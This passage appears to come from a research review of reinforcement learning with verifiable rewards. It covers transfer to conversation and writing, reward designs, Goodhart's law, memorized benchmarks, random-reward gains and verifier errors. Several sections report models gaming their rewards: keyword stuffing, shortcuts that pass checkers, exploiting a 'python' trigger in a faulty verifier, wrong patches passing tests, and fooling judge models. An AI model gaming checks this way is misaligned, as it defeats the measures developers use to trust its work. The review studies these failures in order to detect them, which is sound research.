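Three scores improved over the unmodified loop, and BBH rose by ten points. The WinoGrande score fell below the untrained model's. Practicing mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model medicine, so the MedQA gain probably reflects better use of what it already knew, or clearer answers. All four benchmarks and the mathematics tests have fixed correct answers, so these gains don't show whether self-play improves skills that have no answer key.

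## Do gains on checkable tasks reach conversation and writing?

It is hard to tell from existing models whether the gains described so far extend to tasks without an answer key, such as conversation and writing, because developers use a verifier when they train on mathematics and a reward model when they train on conversation. If the model trained on conversation converses better, either the prompts or the reward could be the reason. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately.

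### One model, three kinds of prompt

Each of their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used the same algorithm (PPO) and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times. The prompts came from one of three sources, or from a mixture of two:

- **Mathematics:** competition problems. One asks how likely it is that a four-digit number made from the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is odd.
- **Many subjects:** questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering.
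- **Chat:** ordinary requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

For mathematics, a program checks whether the final answer matches the reference (3/4 in the example). For the many-subject questions, a small language model makes this comparison. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the whole answer without being given a reference.

The table shows the results. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model (Qwen2-72B-Instruct) compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for answer length.

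| Prompts | Reward | MATH 500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | language-model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
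| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores hardly depend on how the model trained. Chat training brought the MATH 500 score to 79.2, almost the same as mathematics training, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training scored 2.6 points higher on the harder AIME problems, but two runs of the same mixture with different random seeds differed by 1.5 points there, so much of that lead may be due to chance.

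Some of the benefit of training on mathematics with a verifier reaches conversation. This training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, while chat training with a reward model raised it to 61.2. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain from mathematics training was 45% as large as the gain from chat training, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large.

### What conversation gains from mathematics

Part of the benefit probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, 26% of its answers hit the length limit before mathematics training with a verifier, and 3% did afterward. A solution that never reaches a final answer gets no reward, so the training discourages rambling, which also helps in conversation.

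If so, a model that already works as an assistant should gain less. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Chat training with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. The Llama model also gained less in mathematics, so its earlier training may not be the only reason for its small gains in chat. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base behaved like the 4-billion-parameter base model. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.2 to 35.6 after mathematics training and to 63.6 after chat training.

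The researchers attribute the mathematics gains to better reasoning rather than better formatting. On MATH 500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors affected only 1.8% of answers even before training. However, the researchers counted endless repetition as a reasoning error, so some of the improvement may come from less repetition.

### Why the gain levels off

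Most of the benefit to conversation came early in the mathematics training. After five passes through the problems, the model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and ten more passes added only 2.7 points. Over the same ten passes, chat training with the reward model added 18.8 points.

Training on more questions didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, another team's model, trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects with the same language-model verifier. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, no better than this study's model that trained on 5,000. The other team used its own training settings, so this comparison is less exact than those in the table. By contrast, a model trained on just 1,000 chat prompts with the reward model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

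Further training against the verifier does little for conversation because the verifier checks only the final answer. A clear solution and a muddled one that both end in 3/4 get the same reward. Someone asking about hotels in Hong Kong wants suggestions that fit their budget and an answer that is easy to use, and the verifier rewards neither.

A reward model can reward these qualities, but it needs prompts where answers can show them. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when training used mathematics problems, but 12.7 when it used questions from many subjects, where good answers can differ more.

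Mixing mathematics and chat prompts gave most of the benefit of each. With an even split and a reward model scoring both halves, MATH 500 stayed at 78.6 and AlpacaEval 2 reached 54.0. When a verifier scored the mathematics half instead, MATH 500 was 2.4 points higher and AlpacaEval 2 was 7.5 points lower.

The researchers also trained the model on mathematics and chat in sequence, which took twice as many steps. Mathematics followed by chat gave their best MATH 500 score for this model, 83.2, and an AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.8. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2 but hardly changed the Arena-Hard score. Constraint training had caused a larger drop on AlpacaEval 2 in a model that was already a competent assistant.

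### How much the comparison can show

A language model judged all these conversations, and the size of the gap depends on which model is the judge. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again, the chat-trained model still came first, but its lead over the mathematics-trained model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The chat-trained model wrote longer answers, but length isn't the main reason for its lead, since it still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after an adjustment for length and formatting. The reward model and both judges may still share preferences that people don't.

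The score of 61.2 also depends on the reward model. Two smaller reward models from the same family gave about 54 on AlpacaEval 2, though slightly higher scores on Arena-Hard.

The researchers point out that a good reward model may give higher scores to correct answers and sound reasoning. Chat training would then reward correctness even without an answer key. The mathematics results therefore don't show that a model can do without rewards for correctness.

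The study also has no run that combines chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no reference answers. Such a run could disprove the researchers' conclusion that gains in conversation require a reward model. The researchers didn't train on logic puzzles or countable constraints either. Training on puzzles can improve mathematics scores, so it might also help a base model in conversation up to a point, but that is a guess.

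### Checks taken from a good answer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained on chat prompts and used programs to do all the scoring. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrote good answers to each request, listed the points an answer should cover, and picked keywords for each point. It also wrote short Python functions to check style, such as length and formatting.

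For each point, the program lists the keywords in the order they appear in the model's answer and in the reference. For the cream in a tiramisu, the keywords might be egg yolks, sugar and mascarpone. The program then finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, even if other keywords come between them. The score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the longer list.

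| Keywords in the model's answer | Longest shared sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| egg yolks, sugar, mascarpone | 3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| sugar, egg yolks, mascarpone | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| mascarpone, mascarpone | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| egg yolks, sugar, mascarpone, all repeated three times | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

The last row shows how the formula discourages keyword stuffing. When the researchers rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to fit more in. It averaged 17.8 on five benchmarks of conversation and instruction following, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

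Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B-Base averaged 9.6 on these benchmarks. Training on the same prompts with a Skywork reward model raised the average to 28.8. Most of the full method's lead over the reward model came from two instruction-following tests, and their scores on AlpacaEval 2 were close, at 23.7 and 22.4. So a program can match a reward model on chat prompts if its checks come from a good answer to the same request. Training the same base model on 10,000 mathematics problems with an ordinary verifier raised the average to only 22.6, which agrees with the pattern Yin and colleagues found.

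Some of this success comes from learning from a stronger model's answers. Plain imitation of 10,000 such answers gave 26.7, and imitation of 100,000 gave 30.5. The checks also ignore meaning. "Throw away the egg yolks, replace the sugar with salt and leave out the mascarpone" would get full marks for content because it has all three keywords in the right order, while a good recipe without eggs would lose marks.

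### Choosing the better of two answers

Another way to get a checkable reward is to have the model choose between answers instead of writing one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, started with existing collections in which each request comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They showed the model both answers in random order and asked which was better. The model could reason first but had to finish with A or B, which a program then checked.

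For example, the model might be given two tiramisu recipes, one of which leaves out the coffee and the quantities. To choose the better one, it has to take into account what a cook needs. The researchers hope it will do the same when it writes a recipe itself.

Training on these questions alone made the model's responses very short, probably because the rewarded response is a single letter. So the researchers added about 1,000 ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, and gave this part of the training a weight of 0.1. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. "Preference prompts" are the requests from the multiple-choice questions, and "general prompts" are a more varied set that includes creative writing and role-playing.

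| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative Writing V3 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 55.6 | 32.7 |
| Reward model, 20,000 preference prompts | 21.5 | 63.8 | 33.9 |
| Multiple choice, plus 1,000 preference prompts | 25.1 | 68.5 | 35.6 |
| Reward model, 20,000 general prompts | 28.8 | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| Multiple choice, plus 1,000 general prompts | 39.4 | 75.7 | 40.8 |

Multiple-choice training beat reward-model training with both sets of prompts, by 1.8 and 3.3 points on average. But the small reward-model part seems to matter a lot, since replacing its 1,000 preference prompts with general ones raised the average by 5.2 points with the same multiple-choice questions. The main comparisons don't include a run on those 1,000 prompts alone, so it is unclear how much the multiple-choice questions contributed.

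They probably did contribute something beyond the preference labels. When the researchers used the same pairs for DPO, which doesn't ask the model to choose between them, the average rose only to 33.8. The method did less for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Its average was half a point higher than with the reward model, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was lower (45.5 compared with 48.3). The researchers suggest that a model needs strong reasoning to benefit from the method.

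The program can confirm that the model chose the answer someone preferred, but not that the preference was sound. If the person who labelled the recipes liked the longer one, the model earns a reward for favouring length. The multiple-choice questions also give the model practice only in judging, not in writing, and a reader can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either.

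### Finding the spy

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes SpyRL, a method that trains a model on writing tasks by turning them into a game. Five copies of the model play as writers. Four receive the full writing prompt or document, and the fifth, the spy, receives a version with part of the text hidden. All five write a story or summary, then each reads all five texts and votes on which player is the spy.

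The program knows who the spy is because it assigned the role. It gives each voter a reward of 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. Each writer's reward depends on the votes:

- spy's reward = −β × (s − c)
- each other writer's reward = (β/4) × (s − c) − λ × (v − c)

Here s is the number of votes for the spy, c is the average number of votes for the other four writers, and v is the number of votes for the writer in question. The developer sets β and λ. Suppose both are 1, three players vote for the spy, and Ana and Ben get one vote each.

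| Writer | Votes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| Ana | 1 | 0.125 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.125 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1.125 |
| Dan | 0 | 1.125 |

The rewards add up to zero, so one writer can gain only if others lose. The spy has a harder job, so the system also subtracts each role's usual reward. Without this correction, training made the model worse on average at mathematics and general reasoning. Training alternates between voting and writing, because a fixed voter would eventually fail to tell improved texts apart.

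The results for writing are strong. On the WritingPrompts collection, GPT-4o preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's stories to the untrained model's 81% of the time. Ten doctoral students, who didn't know which model had written which story, ranked the trained model's stories higher 80% of the time. They also preferred its stories to those of models trained with R-Zero (78.5%) and Absolute Zero (74%). The students' rankings are better evidence of what readers prefer than any of the conversation scores above.

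The untrained model's ability is harder to judge. The appendix names an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, but the reported MATH 500 score of 68.2 is lower than the 71.6 that Yin and colleagues measured for the base version. If training started from a base model, the untrained model would have been easier to beat.

The method also relies on a judge more than the name "self-verifiable" reward suggests. A program can check the votes, but a language model casts them, and the writers' rewards come from those votes. The game adds a way to train that judge without human labels.

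Its votes do seem to reflect quality. Over 100 games each for stories and summaries, GPT-4o ranked texts with more votes lower. But the comparison includes the spies, who should attract more votes and write worse texts because they lack information. The evidence would be more convincing if the same relationship held among the four writers who had the full prompt, since most of the training consists of telling their texts apart.

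Even a perfect voter would look for signs of missing information. This works for summaries, because a writer who hasn't read a fifth of the report will probably leave something out. It works less well for stories. Voters have no reason to suspect the author of a dull story that uses every detail of the prompt, or to single out one writer for a false statement that all five make. The instructions also call for fresh imagery, subtext and a turning point, so people supplied part of the standard for good writing.

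Wang and colleagues compared SpyRL with training in which a language model scored each story against written criteria. On WritingPrompts, SpyRL's stories won 59% of comparisons against the model trained on Qwen3.5-27B's scores and 49% against the model trained on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, which probably favoured the model trained on its scores. But the models trained on written criteria had only 50 rounds of training, while SpyRL's standard runs had 100. Outside scoring cost about $200 with Qwen and $900 with GPT-4o, and SpyRL needed none.

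The researchers also tested whether each skill carried over to the others. A model trained to write and solve mathematics problems in the game wrote worse stories than the untrained model, winning 40.9% of comparisons. It also did worse on all five summarisation tests. Training on summaries helped with stories, with a win rate of 59.1%. Training on stories helped less with summaries, with win rates between 51.8% and 56.1%. In the same kind of test, the untrained model scored between 50.9% and 52.4% against itself, so the smallest of these gains may be chance.

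The loss after mathematics training seems to conflict with the gain Yin and colleagues found in conversation, but the two studies used different rewards and tests. A model can learn to finish its answers without learning to tell a story. The mathematics game may also have taught a style that doesn't suit fiction.

### Variety, facts and obedience

Average ratings can hide other changes, such as the loss of variety already seen in self-play. A model might get good ratings by writing the same good story again and again. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes domains where training with verifiable rewards alone collapses diversity. Its method trains a second model to distinguish the main model's outputs from human examples, and rewards the main model both for passing the verifier and for resembling the human examples. In three domains, this produced more varied outputs, a closer match to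 human style and less reward hacking, with the same accuracy gains as RLVR. The method needs a moderate number of human examples, and training can be unstable.

Rewards from a program don't always reduce variety. Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each request and measured how much their wording overlapped. The overlap was 24.0 with their keyword and style checks and 23.9 with a reward model. The wording was therefore about as varied with the checks as with a reward model, but differently worded answers can still express the same ideas. The students' novelty ratings of SpyRL's stories don't show whether ideas vary between stories, because each rating applies to a single story. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how models trained with RLVR respond when their instructions give them a persona.

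There is more evidence about factual accuracy. *KnowRL* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models do better on GPQA's science questions but no better, and sometimes worse, on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning often increased the number of false statements, and evidence that longer reasoning doesn't reliably make answers more accurate.

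The usual reward encourages guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, saying "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. The language-model verifier that Yin and colleagues used for questions across many subjects encourages guessing even more. It gives 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 when it finds no final answer, so a model trained with it scores better by inventing an answer than by leaving the question open.

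A response can also reach a correct final answer while making false statements in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses this by scoring the factual accuracy of each reasoning step and adjusting the reward for the words in that step. *KnowRL* adds a reward for factual accuracy and reports fewer errors without a loss of reasoning ability. Both reward accuracy separately because rewarding correct final answers hadn't been enough.

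Longer reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that a small reasoning model followed fewer instructions when forced to reason for longer, and that reinforcement learning which favoured longer reasoning had a similar effect. This may be because a long chain of reasoning puts more text between the request and the answer, so the model fails to meet some of the original conditions. A simple change made the model somewhat better at following instructions but slightly worse at solving problems.

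*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that prompting models to reason step by step, without new training, caused a similar drop in scores on IFEval and another benchmark. So at least part of the problem comes from the reasoning itself rather than the verifier. The most effective remedy was using a separate classifier to decide when the model should reason.

Training with a reward model can also lower instruction-following scores. In the multiple-choice study, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 72.6 on IFEval before training and 67.3 after training with a reward model on the preference prompts. It scored 75.4 after training on the general prompts, which included instruction-following tasks.

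## How can one test whether a proxy stands in for the skill?

Many of the gains described so far have more than one explanation. When puzzle training raises a mathematics score, the model may be reasoning better, or it may only have learned to finish its answers. To find out which, a developer has to know the ways a proxy can fail and test for each one.

### Four ways to fail

- A proxy can omit part of the skill. A word counter takes no account of whether the cream sets.
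- An answer can pass by a shortcut. "Mascarpone mascarpone" meets both conditions of the tiramisu request.
- Training can displace qualities that the proxy doesn't reward. Reinforcement learning on puzzles cut backtracking on olympiad problems by 80%, as Maniparambil and colleagues found.
- The verifier can make mistakes. The answer key has 1/2, and the checker rejects 0.5.

Specialists in educational testing have long treated omissions and shortcuts as threats to *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The construct is the ability being tested, which nobody can observe directly. A driving exam with only written questions omits most of driving, which specialists call construct under-representation. If the longest option in a multiple-choice reading test is usually correct, candidates can score well without reading the passage. This is called construct-irrelevant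 variance, because the scores vary with something other than reading ability.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a shortcut of this kind in a training task. The model sees labelled examples and has to find the rule behind the labels, but the checker only tests whether the labels come out right. Suppose the examples are ten trains, and the eastbound ones all have a red carriage. A model can skip the rule and write "train 1 goes east, train 2 goes west", and so on. The checker is correct to accept the labels, but the model didn't have to find the rule to produce them. One trained model took this shortcut on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

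Studying a proxy closely enough will reveal its omissions and shortcuts. Detecting displacement, where training on the proxy weakens the model's other abilities, requires measuring those abilities before and after training, because displacement depends on what the model could already do and how training changes it.

### Why a good correlation can break

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 answers with the proxy, asks people to rate the same answers, and finds that the two sets of scores rise together. The model wrote those answers before anyone rewarded it for a high proxy score, so the correlation may not hold after training. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, which researchers now call Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height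 correlates with ability among people in general, but the tallest applicants are unlikely to be the best players.

A small model shows how much a correlation can promise. Let the proxy score be the sum of two independent parts:

proxy = skill + unrelated part

Both parts average 0 and have a variance of 1, so the correlation between proxy and skill is 1/√2, or 0.71. If both also follow a normal distribution, then

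expected skill = proxy × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(unrelated part)) = proxy / 2

An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected skill of 2, and the other 2 points come from the unrelated part. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works out this formula and concludes that expected skill still rises with the proxy score, even though half of the effort goes into selecting for noise. In the paper's experiments, however, the true reward did not always rise with the proxy, so simple noise can't have been the only problem.

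The relation no longer holds if the unrelated part has a distribution with a different shape. Suppose it is 0 for 99% of answers, +10 points for the 0.5% that use a shortcut, and −10 points for the 0.5% that the checker misreads. The average is still 0 and the variance still 1, so the correlation is still 0.71. The table compares the expected skill in the two cases.

| Proxy score | Expected skill, normal unrelated part | Expected skill, rare shortcut |
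|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | −3.9 |
| 8 | 4 | −2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |

With the rare shortcut, the proxy is nearly perfect up to a score of about 5. Above that, it mostly selects bad answers. To score 6 without the shortcut, an answer has to be six standard deviations better than average. An answer four standard deviations below average also scores 6 if it uses the shortcut, and these answers are about 110 times as common as those that score 6 without it.

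A developer who checked 100 answers before training would have a 61% chance of seeing no shortcut. But training reinforces high-scoring answers, so the model is likely to find the shortcut and then use it often.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the general result, which depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal weakens only slowly as the measure rises. If it follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, the correlation can become negative. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes regressional Goodhart, which is selection for noise, from extremal Goodhart, where behaviour changes sharply once the optimisation goes far enough. It considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate, and the table shows why, since scores below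 5 give no warning.

The goal and the gap may also be related. In constraint training, for example, each extra word about the flower shop's prices could break a constraint, so making a response more useful tended to lower its proxy score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. It finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values are rare in both. It also constructs a case where extreme values are frequent in the gap and over-optimisation does occur.

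### Remembered answers

A higher score on an outside benchmark may not mean transfer, because the model may have seen the benchmark's problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by showing models only the beginning of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and gave the right answer, 7.

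Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. The general Qwen2.5-7B, which many of the experiments described earlier started from, did so for 21.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the models, none of the three reproduced the rest of any problem exactly.

Memory alone doesn't explain a gain, since the model had the same memory before training, but its score can rise without any improvement in reasoning if training makes it more likely to use what it remembers. This is less of a risk with AIME 2025 than with AIME 2024. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B could complete four of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

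### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the verifier with a coin toss, so each answer earned 1 or 0 regardless of its content. They also tried several other rewards, and the table shows how many points each one added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
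| Incorrect | a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin toss, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. With random rewards, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

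A random reward carries no information about the answer, so the gain must come from something else in the training. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the clipping rule, which typically stops an update from raising a token's probability much beyond 1.2 times its old value. Past that limit, lucky rewards no longer raise the probability, but unlucky ones still lower it. A token with a probability of 0.85 never reaches the limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in Python code, although it couldn't run the code. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% in training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

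Wu and colleagues believe the main cause is memorization, a hypothesis also proposed in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). They wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions the model can't have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and they report that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models. They suggest that a strong model benefits because it writes few wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

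In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints saved during OLMo 2's pretraining and found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, where memorized answers can't help. In one experiment, they trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

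Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. One checkpoint's score still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The increase is less surprising than it looks because 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers, which the random reward did not use.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, since the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. But a developer doesn't need to know the cause to test a proxy. If rewards assigned at random can raise a score by 21 points, a higher score than the untrained model's doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward.

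### Format, model family and sample size

The format reward in the table gave credit for any filled answer box and still raised the score by 13.8 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with worked examples or a request to reason step by step, neither of which requires training. On BBH, most of the gain from the environments written by Claude disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

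Most of the evidence also comes from one model family. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use a Qwen model. This is a particular problem because Qwen models respond unusually well to almost any reward. Results often differ when researchers compare families. For example, Reasoning Gym's tasks helped a Qwen model far more than a Llama model of the same size.

The tests are often too small as well. At an accuracy of 20%, a score on AIME's 30 problems has a standard error of about seven points. Sampling 32 answers to each problem averages out the random variation in the answers, but not the variation due to which 30 problems are on the exam. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of that second variation, though one exam still covers very little of mathematics.

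Pass@1 alone can't separate new ability from more reliable use of old ability, so researchers need pass@k as well. A table of which problems each version solved helps even more, because averages can hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a case of training without an answer key in which, across three models, 21.6% of all problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, even though the models' pass@1 scores stayed level or rose.

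### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Let a be the share of wrong answers it accepts and r the share of correct answers it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference that training can learn from is

J = 1 − a − r

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. The rates in the next table come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and J is calculated from those rates.

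| Verifier and material | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge model, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge model, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, the wrong answers in the AceMath test were made by corrupting correct ones, and these may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

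Rules that compare answers mostly fail by rejecting correct ones, and small details of the set-up change how many they reject. Four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Tests of computer code tend to accept wrong code. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker making repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Language models used as checkers can be worse, and Llama-3-70B accepted about 81% of responses with no real content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase.

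Random errors mostly slow training down. In an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, so a low J is riskier for some models than for others. False acceptances also seem to do more harm than false rejections. In a programming task with J held at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

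Errors that follow a pattern have different effects from random errors. If a verifier keeps rejecting one kind of correct answer, the model gets less practice and may learn to avoid that kind. One model started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. A verifier that regularly accepts wrong answers may do no harm if the model can't trigger the error. Faulty tests for Python problems raised training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on other tests unchanged.

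False acceptances do the most damage when the model can trigger them reliably. In an arithmetic experiment built with Reasoning Gym, a deliberately faulty verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

A verifier's error rate measured before training can be close to zero if the model hardly ever writes the text that triggers the error, as with the rare shortcut in the variance example. The same verifier can become useless a few hundred steps later. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training.

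### The consistency test

A developer can catch the most basic faults before training begins. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model that operates a computer through its screen, keeps a generated task only if the verifier rejects the starting state and accepts a reference solution. This removes tasks that are already complete when the model begins and tasks whose reference solution fails.

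Suppose the task is to change the sugar in a recipe file from 100 g to 80 g, and the verifier searches the file for "80 g". It rejects the original file and accepts the reference solution, so it passes the test. But it would also accept a file from which the model had deleted everything except "80 g", and it would reject a correct recipe with "80g" written without the space. One of the faulty Reasoning Gym scorers gives full marks to any non-empty answer, and it would also pass the test if the starting state were an empty answer.

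The test only shows that the verifier and the reference solution agree. The Tencent team points out that both can miss the same error, so it adds two probes. One alters a successful result into a plausible but wrong one, which the verifier should reject. The other builds a different valid result, which the verifier should accept. For the recipe, the wrong result might be a file with the right sugar but no eggs, and the valid one a file with "80g". The team also looks for new errors in the model's real attempts, and any repaired verifier has to pass all the checks again.

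Passing all of these checks still only means that the verifier scores its own task correctly.

### A test protocol

To find out whether the task itself is a good proxy, a developer can run six comparisons, each of which removes one alternative explanation.

| Comparison | What it rules out if the gain remains |
|---|---|
| New templates of the kind practised | the model only learned particular templates or values |
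| Whole task families kept out of training | the model only learned methods for the families it practised |
| Open-ended answers, compared by people or several judge models | the proxy left out or displaced what users want |
| The same training with random rewards | any training on these prompts would have helped |
| A second model family | the gain depends on one family's pretraining |
| Direct training on the skill at equal compute | the developer could have spent the compute better |

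New templates should be about as hard as the old ones, which wasn't true of IFBench. Testing the model on both sets before and after training helps, because the developer can then compare gains rather than scores. The developer should also search for near-copies between the two sets, like those that IFTrain and IFBench share.

Keeping a whole family of tasks out of training takes more care, because related tasks can have different names. A developer could compare the programs that solve them, much as R-Diverse does to find repeated questions. If a training task and a test task need nearly the same program, they belong to the same family. Outside benchmarks should be newer than the model's training data or come from a generator, like the one Wu and colleagues used for arithmetic.

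For the open-ended comparison, the requests should have no added constraints, and the judges shouldn't include the model that supplied the reward. Adding more judge models helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models make such similar mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes. In another case, models trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge used to check them. People should therefore judge some of the comparisons. Two hundred human judgments are enough to be useful, since a win rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a true preference of 60% could usually be distinguished from chance.

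The random-reward run should use the same prompts and number of steps as the real one. It needs several seeds, and the developer should report their average rather than the best. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this control would reduce the gain credited to correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7. A second control that rewards only the format shows how much of the gain came from learning to fill in the answer box. Random rewards can also damage a model, which makes any real reward look good by contrast, so the comparison must also include the untrained model with a well-chosen prompt.

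The second model family should have a different pretraining history from the first. OLMo is a good choice because its training data are public, so a developer can search them for the test problems. If the proxy helps only one family, it may still be worth using for that one, but the developer can conclude little about the task in general.

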